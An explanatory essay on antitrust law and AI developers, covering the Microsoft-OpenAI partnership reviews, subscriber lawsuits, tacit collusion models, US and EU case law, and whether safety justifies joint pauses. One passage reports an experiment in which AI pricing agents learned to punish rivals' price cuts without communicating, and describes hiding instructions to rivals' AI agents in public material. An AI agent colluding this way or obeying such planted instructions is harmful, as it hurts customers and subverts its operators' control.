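*Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. Private plaintiffs have continued to pursue antitrust claims. In July 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts) reported a court order that could lead to a hearing for Elon Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. His company SpaceXAI also sued Apple and OpenAI over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. According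 to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*, SpaceXAI settled with Apple on confidential terms. The case against OpenAI continued. Musk competes with OpenAI, so he would gain from weakening its alliance with Microsoft whether or not that alliance harms customers.

### Influence, control and the UK decision on OpenAI

Merger law applies only if one company gains enough control over another. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes three levels of control in UK law. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control is the ability to decide it, and a controlling interest gives full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves up to the next.

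The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft eventually agreed. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and the time limit for reviewing Microsoft's acquisition of that influence had long passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began to look into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered him a job within days, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him. He was back as chief executive within the week. The CMA thought Microsoft's part in these events might show that it had gained control of OpenAI.

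In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft was the largest investor and had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, but it had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI chose which models to develop. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft had exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, though it kept exclusivity over the capacity that serves OpenAI's models to software developers. The companies had changed important terms during the CMA's review, and the CMA might have decided differently a year earlier.

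TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' suggestion that government pressure to promote growth may have influenced the decision, which came one day after the formal inquiry opened. The timing is weak evidence of such pressure, because the CMA had already been gathering information for 15 months. Despite the word "clears" in the headline, the CMA never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition, because it found that it had no jurisdiction.

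Other partnerships fell outside merger law. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, and in 2024 it reached the same conclusion about Google's influence over Anthropic. That year, the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

### Hiring the team instead of buying the firm

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. In the US, hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence usually don't require a merger filing in advance, so antitrust agencies may learn of such a deal from the news.

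The CMA treated the hiring and the associated licence as a merger, then allowed it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's authority also regarded the deal as a merger in principle, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Several EU countries had asked the European Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

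When a company hires another developer's team, news reports look much the same whether that developer was failing or being excluded. Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a result of concentration if staff left because Inflection could no longer afford to compete, but a cause of it if Microsoft wanted to remove a future rival. Internal estimates of how Inflection would have done on its own, and offers from other buyers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

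### The ChatGPT subscribers' case against Microsoft

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California in October 2025. Nobody disputed that Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract, only what it did, so the plaintiffs did not have to infer an agreement from the companies' behaviour. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that the contract obliged OpenAI to buy computing capacity only from Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant called Copilot. It also alleges that Microsoft held back capacity as demand for ChatGPT grew, which kept OpenAI's prices up and its quality down. Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs asked for triple damages and for Microsoft to divest or separate its generative AI business.

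The complaint relies on two price comparisons. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek set off a price war in early 2025, OpenAI allegedly charged 100 to 200 times as much as its competitors per token, the unit of text by which developers bill software companies. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy capacity from Google, and OpenAI's token prices allegedly fell by 80 percent immediately. The plaintiffs call this a natural experiment.

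It would be a better experiment with a comparison group of similar models whose developers had no change in supply, because token prices were falling across the industry. If those models' prices fell by 60 percent over the same period, OpenAI's would probably have dropped from 100 to about 40 anyway, and the new supply could explain only the further drop from 40 to 20. The comparison with DeepSeek has a similar weakness unless the models were equally good.

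In addition, the plaintiffs paid for subscriptions, not tokens, and by their own account the subscription price hardly changed. Those who left in 2024 had last paid $19.99 or $20 a month, and those still subscribing in October 2025 were paying the same. Their loss would therefore have to come from slower answers and delayed features, which the complaint alleges but which are much harder to value. Under the terms the CMA described in early 2025, OpenAI also could not use other companies' chips to serve the customers who buy tokens. Unless those terms changed before June, Google's chips could have lowered token prices only indirectly, by freeing capacity at Microsoft.

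Microsoft's motive is also unclear. It shared in OpenAI's revenue, so withholding chips from ChatGPT would have cost it money, although it might have hoped to earn more from Copilot. An ordinary chip shortage would have caused the same delays. Records showing that Microsoft had spare chips while it refused OpenAI's requests for them would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs.

In *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, Miller (2026) reported from an April hearing that Microsoft told the court the alleged injury was indirect and speculative. The argument has a basis in federal law under *Illinois Brick* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that generally only direct buyers can recover damages for an overcharge. The ChatGPT subscribers bought from OpenAI, which bought from Microsoft. Microsoft also wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration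 under OpenAI's user terms.

In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal alone does not show that he accepted Microsoft's argument about indirect injury. It also leaves open whether Microsoft withheld chips, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

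Even if the subscribers could prove everything they allege, it would explain ChatGPT's price and quality better than it would explain why there are so few frontier developers. A restriction that held back the market leader would have left more room for Anthropic, Google and newcomers.

### Shared investors, suppliers and directors

Companies with financial ties can compete less hard without any understanding between them. Suppose Google is considering a price cut for Gemini that would add $100 million to its own profit and take $60 million from Anthropic's. With no stake in Anthropic, Google gains the full $100 million. If it owned 10 percent of Anthropic, it would bear $6 million of Anthropic's loss and gain $94 million. At 50 percent it would gain $70 million. In general, a cut that earns G and costs the rival L is worth making only if

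G > sL

where s is the stake. A small stake therefore deters only cuts that were barely worth making. Non-voting shares have this effect on Google's incentives even though they give it no vote on Anthropic's prices. If Google also sells Anthropic compute, it has a second reason to hold back, since a shrinking Anthropic would rent fewer chips.

An outside investor with equal stakes in two rivals cares about their combined profit. It would prefer not to see a price cut that earned one company $100 million but cost the other $120 million. But investors don't set prices, so this preference affects prices only if it influences managers through votes, pay or private conversations.

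The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised fares on the average US route by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and found that the link came from the airlines' market shares, which formed part of the ownership measure, and not from who owned the airlines. Overlapping ownership is therefore a reason to look for weaker competition, but other evidence is needed to show that it occurred.

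Suppliers matter mainly because of what they learn about their partners. The FTC staff found that cloud companies could see data on their partners' finances, model performance and infrastructure needs, and that partners might place engineers in each other's offices. A cloud company that knows when a rival will need thousands of extra chips can guess when the rival's next model is due. It could then hurry or delay its own release, so access to the information does not show that competition weakened.

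Shared directors are the one link between companies that US law restricts directly. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small overlaps. According to the FTC report, Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up that seat in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

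Breaks like these make it possible to test whether the ties softened competition between Microsoft and OpenAI. If they did, Copilot and ChatGPT should have begun to compete harder on price or features once the ties loosened, relative to pairs of rivals without such ties, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Board papers would be more direct evidence if they showed that a manager dropped a product or a price cut to protect the value of the company's stake.

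## Parallel conduct and agreement: where the law draws the line

Outsiders seldom see board papers. They usually see only parallel conduct, meaning that several rivals did the same thing at about the same time. Suppose five developers all raise the price of a subscription from $20 to $25 within a month. Memory chips may have become more expensive for all of them. One developer may have raised its price for its own reasons, and the others may have found it profitable to follow. Each may have wanted to stay at $20 to win the others' customers, but raised its price because it expected them to retaliate. Or their executives may have promised one another to charge $25. Customers pay $25 in every case, but only the promise is clearly an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

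A rise in costs is the easiest explanation to check. If it is correct, developers that bought their memory in advance should raise prices later or by less, and other companies that run AI models on the same chips should be raising theirs too.

Following a leader is harder to tell from tacit collusion. When one developer raises its price, some of its customers leave, so a rival can charge more and still keep most of its own. Following the increase is profitable immediately, whatever other firms do next. In tacit collusion, a firm could profit immediately by undercutting its rivals, but refrains only because of how they would respond later. A pricing team's forecasts could distinguish the two if they show whether the team expected a price cut to be profitable until rivals responded.

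### What makes restraint last

Economists model tacit collusion as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice period after period. Each firm earns C per period while all of them cooperate by keeping prices high. A firm that defects by cutting its price earns D for one period, before the others react. They then cut their prices too, and it earns P in every later period. The firm values a dollar of profit in the next period at δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth C/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth D + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds if

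δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

With D = 16, C = 10 and P = 6, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. The last column of the table changes one assumption and describes a race to build better models.

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting, then earning 6 | Value of defecting, then earning 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 124 |

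The discount factor depends on the length of a period, which is the time rivals need to notice a defection and respond. Suppose the profits are yearly and a firm values next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's. If a defection stays hidden for four years, the discount factor for the whole period is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and cooperation survives. If it stays hidden for five, the factor is 0.59 and cooperation fails. Rivals notice a published price within days, but a research project can stay secret for much longer.

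Cooperation is also harder with more firms. If N identical firms share a market equally and a defector briefly takes all of it, D is N times C. If a price war then eliminates everyone's profit, P is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/N. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

The same condition applies to a secret cartel, because no court will enforce its agreement. Talking still helps rivals coordinate. Leslie (2025), in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*, argues that rivals who talk can negotiate and revise a price, arrange to punish cheating and clear up misunderstandings, whereas silent rivals have to guess. But both groups could end up at the same price, so the price alone does not show whether anyone talked.

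### Why a capability race is different

After a price war starts, a defector has no advantage left. A developer that breaks a shared slowdown might keep its advantage for years, because a better model brings in revenue and researchers and can help to build the next one. The last column of the table shows the case where the defector goes on earning 12 per period, more than the 10 it earned by cooperating. Defecting is then better at every discount factor, as it is whenever the defector's later profit is at least C, because the defector gains at once and loses nothing afterwards. More patient developers are less tempted to defect when defection starts a price war, but here they are more tempted. The gain from defecting rises from 8 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 24 at 0.9.

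Something outside the game would have to enforce the slowdown. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fine or a lost contract would have to cost the defector at least 24, which is more than the profit from two periods of cooperation. If inspectors caught only half of all defections, the penalty would have to be at least 48.

All this assumes that leads last, but recent ones have been short. If rivals catch up that fast, the defector's profit soon falls below C and the ordinary condition applies again. Developers may also care about more than profit. One that expected an all-out race to end in disaster might slow down even if no rival did.

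If leads do last, rivals cannot sustain a slowdown just by anticipating one another's reactions. Developers that slowed down together would then probably have either separate reasons for doing so or an enforceable commitment. An unenforceable promise would be a less believable explanation, since each developer would have wanted to break it.

### How American courts infer an agreement

The modern rules begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). In 1934, the manager of two affiliated cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, with each copy of the letter naming all eight as addressees. He demanded that they require cinemas showing a film after its first run to charge at least 25 cents and not to show it in a double bill. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed the restrictions in several cities, and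 the Court upheld a finding that they had acted together. Each knew that the others had received the same demands, and each risked losing business if it complied alone. The companies also did not call as witnesses the executives who could have explained the decisions. The Court added that firms can conspire without first exchanging promises, if they knowingly accept an invitation to take part in a common plan.

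Conduct that makes sense for each firm separately is much weaker evidence of an agreement. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954), a new cinema six miles from downtown Baltimore asked each major distributor for first-run films, and all refused. They said a suburban cinema could draw on less than a tenth of the audience of a downtown one. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Court let the verdict stand. It held that a jury may infer an agreement from conscious parallelism, in which firms knowingly act alike, but does not have to. The same distributors had conspired over similar restrictions elsewhere, but that did not prove a conspiracy in Baltimore.

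Plaintiffs now usually have to pass two tests before a trial. The second is summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984) that the evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The Court applied this standard to an alleged conspiracy among rivals in *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Two American companies had accused 21 Japanese-owned or Japanese-controlled firms of selling televisions at a loss for about two decades to drive American makers out. The Court doubted that anyone would pursue such a plan, because the losses were certain, the monopoly profits were still distant, and each member would have done better by leaving the losses to the others. It held that a claim that makes no economic sense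 needs more persuasive evidence than usual, and sent the case back to the lower court.

The Court was partly concerned that mistaken findings of conspiracy in such cases would discourage firms from cutting prices. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) points out that this concern should count for less when the alleged agreement was to raise prices. A slowdown in AI development doesn't fit neatly into either category. It could deprive customers of better products, but a mistaken finding of conspiracy could discourage a developer from delaying a dangerous model on its own initiative.

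The earlier test comes when defendants ask the judge to dismiss a complaint before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) concerned local telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories and resisted new competitors in their own. One company's head had said that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the complaint. It saw an "obvious alternative explanation" for the companies staying out, that former monopolists liked their old arrangement and expected their neighbours to like it too. The companies didn't need to coordinate to resist new competitors either, since each had its own reason to do so.

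At this stage, the facts in the complaint must make it plausible that discovery will produce evidence of an agreement, but the plaintiff doesn't have to show that an agreement is probable. The parties in *Twombly* accepted that a complaint would meet this standard if several competitors had made complex and unprecedented price changes at the same moment for no other apparent reason. The Court chose this standard partly because discovery is so expensive that defendants may settle weak claims to avoid it. The drawback is that plaintiffs need hints of an agreement before they can see the files that would contain the best evidence.

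The Text Messaging litigation shows how much the two tests differ. Four carriers with 90 percent of the American market had replaced their varied and complicated prices with a uniform structure and then all raised prices by a third. In 2010 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, let the complaint go ahead. The Second Circuit (2010) did the same for a complaint against record companies over the price of digital music. But in 2015, after discovery, the Seventh Circuit ruled for the carriers. The plaintiffs had found an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise collusive, but he had also written that T-Mobile did not have to follow the others, which suggests that the company had not promised to.

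### Which plus factors point to agreement

Several of the plus factors that plaintiffs rely on are weak evidence of an agreement, because any oligopoly would show them.

The Ninth Circuit considered six plus factors in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Buyers had accused five guitar makers of agreeing with one another to set minimum advertised prices. Guitar Center, a chain with nearly a third of American retail sales, had pressed each maker to adopt such a policy. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which Guitar Center is the hub, its deals with the makers are the spokes, and an agreement among the makers would be the rim. The buyers had no direct evidence of such an agreement, and two of the three judges found that the plus factors did not suggest one. Among AI developers, a shared chip supplier or cloud company could be the hub.

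A shared motive to agree on prices is very weak evidence that firms did agree, because any firm that could earn more from higher prices has that motive. The Ninth Circuit therefore treated motive as another way of saying that the firms were interdependent. The absence of a motive is more informative, and was a large part of why the claim in *Matsushita* failed.

Acting against self-interest can be strong evidence of an agreement, depending on how much the firm risked. A company that raises a price risks little, because it can usually lower the price again if nobody follows. The court would infer an agreement only from a move so dangerous that no reasonable firm would make it without assurances from its rivals. The guitar makers had taken no such risk, since Guitar Center had promised them large orders in return. Postponing a release by a week costs an AI developer little. Leaving 100,000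 rented chips idle for 90 days, at $2 an hour each, would cost $432 million, and more if rivals used the time to catch up. That would be hard to explain without assurances from rivals, unless the developer had its own reason to wait, such as a failed safety test.

Evidence of what competitors told each other matters much more than evidence that they could have talked. The guitar makers attended trade meetings where, according to the FTC, competitors discussed advertised prices and profit margins. The trade association settled the FTC's case without admitting anything. The majority thought that attendance proved nothing and that the FTC's statute did not require an agreement. Judge Harry Pregerson, who dissented, thought the FTC's findings made an agreement more plausible. AI researchers attend the same conferences and often change employers, so nearly every developer has had the chance to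 talk to its rivals. It would be much stronger evidence if an executive had privately told a rival the date of a future release and the rival had then changed its own.

Any competent company tracks its rivals' public prices and test scores. But companies normally keep their weekly chip use and unfinished training runs secret, so exchanging such figures suggests some kind of coordination. The exchange doesn't show what they were coordinating, because developers might need the same figures to check that they were all meeting a safety standard that left them free to compete on price and quality.

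Evidence of punishment is more useful for telling coordination from ordinary competition than for telling tacit collusion from an agreement. *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which AI agents set prices in a repeated game. The agents learned, without communicating, to answer a rival's price cut with steep cuts of their own and then return to high prices. A firm that matches a price cut may be trying to win back customers rather than punish its rival. If a firm kept losing money until the rival apologized, or if a firm that had undercut the others paid them compensation, a prior agreement would be much more likely.

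The buyers also relied on timing and prices. The makers had adopted their policies over about three years, which the majority thought too slow to suggest a plan. In 2006 the number of guitars sold fell 9.62 percent while the average price rose 6.13 percent, and Pregerson found this the most suspicious fact. But the figures included cheap imports that the makers had not sold, and higher production costs would also have raised prices and reduced sales.

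Pregerson objected mainly that the majority had considered the factors one at a time. He had a point, since facts that are weak evidence separately can be strong evidence together. Leslie (2023), in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation*, similarly insists that a plaintiff never has to prove any particular plus factor. But combining factors helps only if each adds evidence that the others don't, and motive, few sellers and careful attention to rivals' prices largely describe the same oligopoly.

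Courts disagree about how to treat market concentration. Leslie argues that they have created a paradox in which "the most likely conspiracies are the hardest to prove". A cartel is easier to negotiate and hide when it has few members, yet some judges reason that firms in a concentrated market have no need to conspire, and so discount other evidence that they did. Leslie is right that having few sellers doesn't make a secret meeting less suspicious. But concentration makes both cartels and tacit collusion easier, so it does little to show which one occurred.

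### Should tacit collusion be illegal?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that tacit collusion should not count as an agreement. He reasoned that a seller in an oligopoly that considers how rivals will respond is behaving as sensibly as a seller in any other market. A court that ordered it to stop would be telling it to ignore an obvious fact, and might end up setting prices itself. Turner preferred to deal with the cause by breaking up firms in concentrated industries.

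Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in 1969 that concentration makes tacit collusion possible but does not force anyone to take part. Each seller chooses to produce less than it profitably could. A seller that raises its price hoping others will follow is in effect making an offer, which the others accept by raising theirs. Posner thought that fines and damages would deter this as they deter cartels, without judges having to set prices.

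Their disagreement depends largely on whether a firm could know how to obey such a law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, took Turner's side in the 1980s. He thought interdependent pricing was undesirable but found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", as Leslie quotes him. Posner, by then a judge himself, came to see the difficulty too. In his 2015 opinion in favour of the text-messaging carriers, he asked how a seller could avoid liability if charging its most profitable price might be illegal, and warned that antitrust law could turn into price regulation.

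American courts have followed Turner on what counts as an agreement, but they have not broken up oligopolies merely for being oligopolies. A remedy would be even harder to find for a tacit slowdown in AI. A judge who suspects that a price is too high can at least compare it with costs, but has no similar way to measure how quickly a developer would have released its next model if it had ignored its rivals.

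In practice, the line between agreement and interdependence is less clear than Turner's argument implies. Kovacic and colleagues observe that the legal definition of agreement, a conscious commitment to a common scheme, could describe a firm that matches every price rise because it has decided that all firms gain if they all do so. Courts don't read the definition that broadly, but its wording doesn't specify a limit.

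### Concerted practices in Europe

EU law prohibits concerted practices even without an agreement. The Court of Justice defined the concept in its 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment. A company may adapt to its rivals' observed or expected conduct, but it may not make contact with them in a way that removes uncertainty about how they will behave.

In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could support a finding of a concerted practice. Representatives of five Dutch mobile operators had met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers for selling subscriptions. If companies stay in the market after exchanging such information, the Court presumes that they take it into account unless they prove otherwise. An American plaintiff would get no such presumption and would need evidence that the operators had committed to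 a common plan.

Under European law, courts are much more cautious about inferring collusion when authorities have no evidence of contact. Wood pulp producers announced their prices to customers each quarter, often at almost the same time and level. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if nothing else can plausibly explain it. The Court's own experts found another explanation. Paper makers wanted early notice of prices because pulp made up at least half of their costs, and news of each announcement spread quickly through buyers and agents who dealt with several producers. The Court annulled most of the European Commission's decision against the producers.

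Parallel conduct may become harder to distinguish from agreement as companies let software set prices. Prompers and colleagues note that purely parallel conduct remains lawful but can look much like illegal price signalling. They also describe how competitors could hide instructions to one another's AI agents in published material, such as an instruction to raise prices by a set percentage on a given date. Such an instruction would be covert contact between rivals even though the material containing it was public.

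### Signals and invitations in public

Companies have good reasons to announce their plans. Customers need to budget, and investors want to know how a company will use their money. An announcement is more suspicious if only rivals can use it. In 1992 the Justice Department accused US airlines of negotiating through a shared database of fares, in a case the airlines settled. An airline would post a fare increase with a future start date, then change or withdraw it depending on what the others posted. Travellers could not buy tickets at many of these fares, so the postings gave them little useful information.

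The European Commission raised a similar concern about container shipping companies, which had published intended price increases several weeks in advance. The increases were not binding, so customers could not rely on them, but each company could see how the others reacted before committing. In 2016 fourteen companies promised to publish more complete prices and to treat them as binding maximums.

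Section 1 of the American Sherman Act does not cover an invitation to collude that the rival refuses, because there is no agreement. In a 1982 phone call, the president of American Airlines told the head of Braniff, a rival airline, to raise fares by 20 percent and promised to raise his own the next morning. Braniff's chief recorded the call and refused. The Justice Department instead sued under section 2 for attempted monopolization, and an appeals court allowed the claim because the two airlines together dominated flights at Dallas. Such a claim works only if the firms would have had monopoly power between them.

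The FTC has more freedom because its statute against unfair methods of competition does not require an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers and had one main rival. Valassis' chief executive had described on a call with investment analysts how the company would raise its prices, and warned that their price war would resume if the rival went after its customers. The FTC thought investors did not need this much detail.

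Statements about slowing AI are harder to assess. A published essay, such as the one at the centre of the 2026 lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic*, reaches legislators, employees and voters as well as competitors, so the fact that competitors read it is neither surprising nor incriminating. A dated promise to delay a named model only if two named rivals delay theirs would be much closer to what Valassis said on its earnings call.

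### Three delayed releases

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that each plan to release a model in January. Security researchers then publish a way to steal models from a cloud system that all three use. Within a week, all three postpone. Alder waits for three weeks, Birch for seven and Cedar, whose servers need the most repairs, for eleven. A fourth developer uses a different system and releases on time. The three developers are reacting to the same news, and the length of each delay depends on the repairs. Each may be relieved to see the others wait, but that does not make the delays an agreement. Their conduct might suggest an agreement if all three released on the same day despite finishing their repairs weeks apart.

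Now suppose there is no security flaw. Alder's chief executive says in an interview that the company will hold its model until March if Birch and Cedar hold theirs. Neither replies, but both wait until March. The FTC could treat the interview as an invitation to collude even if nobody accepted it. Whether the companies violated Section 1 is a harder question. Plaintiffs would cite *Interstate Circuit* and argue that Birch and Cedar accepted the invitation by acting on it. Birch might answer that Alder's delay gave it time for more testing. A memo showing that Birch expected to lose $300 million by waiting alone, and decided to wait only after the interview, would support the plaintiffs. A test report from before the interview that recommended a delay until March would support Birch. Without documents like these, a court could reasonably decide either way.

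In the last case, an Alder executive tells executives from Birch and Cedar at a private dinner that Alder's model will come out in March. Nobody comments. The following week, Birch and Cedar both move their releases from January to March. Under *T-Mobile Netherlands*, an EU authority could presume that Birch and Cedar had used what they heard, and they would have to show that they had not. An American plaintiff would still have to prove a commitment, though a private disclosure followed by two costly and otherwise unexplained changes would probably be enough to survive a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*. If the three companies then began sending one another weekly records of their chip use, and Birch compensated the others for releasing a week early, it would be hard to deny that they had an agreement.

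The developers might have made the agreement because they sincerely believed the models were unsafe. It would still be an agreement, but their motive could affect whether it was lawful, since American courts condemn some types of agreement outright and weigh the effects of others.

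## When cooperation between rivals is lawful

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar admit that they agreed to hold back their models until March. The plaintiffs no longer need plus factors, and the remaining question is whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Under the per se rule, American courts condemn certain types of agreement, whatever their effects or the reasons for them. Under the rule of reason, they weigh the particular agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

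The per se rule applies to agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. If the three developers had agreed to charge $25 a month, they could not defend themselves by proving that $25 was a fair price or that the money paid for safety research. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead (2025) warns that courts could apply the rule to developers that agree not to undercut one another so that all of them can afford safety testing.

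A case under the rule of reason usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by delaying better products. The defendants must then show that it also benefited competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. The law professor Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had disposed of 97 percent of the rule-of-reason cases he studied from the previous decade at the first step, because the plaintiff had not shown the required harm. Which of the two rules a court applies therefore often decides who wins.

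Rivals can also defend a restriction as ancillary, meaning that it supports legitimate cooperation and is reasonably necessary to it. The idea comes from an English case of 1711, *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time. The promise reduced competition, but without it few people would have paid much for the bakery. Suppose Alder and Birch set up a joint laboratory to test whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons. A promise to keep each other's test data confidential is probably ancillary, because neither would hand over data without it. A promise that neither will release a model before March is much harder to defend as ancillary, since the laboratory could run its tests without that promise.

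A court might still apply the rule of reason to the March agreement, because the Supreme Court has said that judges should condemn a type of agreement outright only after considerable experience with it, and they have little experience with AI pauses. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court also declined to apply the per se rule to college football teams' agreement to limit televised games, because teams must agree on some rules to have a game at all. That exception fits AI badly, because each developer can build and sell a model without its rivals' help. The Court still struck down the television limits under the rule of reason.

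### Can safety justify less competition?

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics prohibited its 69,000 members from bidding against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If they disliked the fee, they could try another engineer, but they could not compare prices first. The society argued that the lowest bidder would do inferior work and endanger the public.

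The trial court made no findings on whether low bids led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that none were necessary. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, lets courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The society's defence made sense only if the ban kept fees up, so it confirmed that the ban harmed competition. Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better and safer products, and an industry that considers itself an exception must persuade Congress, as farm cooperatives and insurers have.

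Developers that defend a joint pause by saying competition pushes them to release dangerous models are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. The Court objected to the engineers' joint ban, but accepted that an individual engineer might sensibly refuse to name a price before understanding a job. By the same reasoning, one developer may delay its own model. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves social goals other than competition.

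In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that AI may be different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a developer. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test.

The point about outsiders is weaker than it first appears, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court considered harm to "the public at large". Scale is a better distinction. The Court was willing to assume that competition occasionally turns out badly, which is tolerable if customers and regulators can correct the mistake afterwards, but they could not correct an extinction. Stevens also argued, however, that Congress should decide when competition is too dangerous, and that argument doesn't get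 weaker as the danger grows. A judge who accepted the catastrophe defence would have to estimate the probability of disaster with and without the pause, and experts disagree about those probabilities.

Another reply is that safety is part of a product's quality. Stevens listed safety among the things competition improves. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, developers gain little by making theirs safer, so a shared test that reveals the difference would strengthen competition. In a separate opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun thought the Court should leave open whether the rule of reason could count benefits other than increased competition, at least for professions, and mentioned quality as a possible example. He still voted against the engineers because their ban applied even when a client gave several engineers full details of the project.

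The quality argument works best for harms that customers care about, such as an assistant that leaks their files. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because each customer bears only a tiny part of the risk and may prefer the more powerful model. It also supports a common test better than a common pause, because test scores help customers compare models, while a pause leaves them with fewer models to choose from.

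European law is slightly more open to these arguments. Under Article 101(3) of the EU treaty, companies may defend a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission accepted that environmental benefits to society can count if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the product's buyers. AI developers could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits everyone, including their customers. A pause by every frontier developer might still fail the condition on eliminating competition, because no frontier competitor would remain outside it.

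### Two cases about slowing technology

Competition authorities have challenged rivals for slowing technology as well as raising prices. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog-control equipment. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would publicize a solution before the others and that all would install new devices on the same dates.

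The government alleged that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices made by outside suppliers and required controls on 1966 models. The carmakers met the earlier date with their own equipment. They may have found a faster solution under pressure, but the sequence is hard to reconcile with their claim that 1967 was the earliest possible date.

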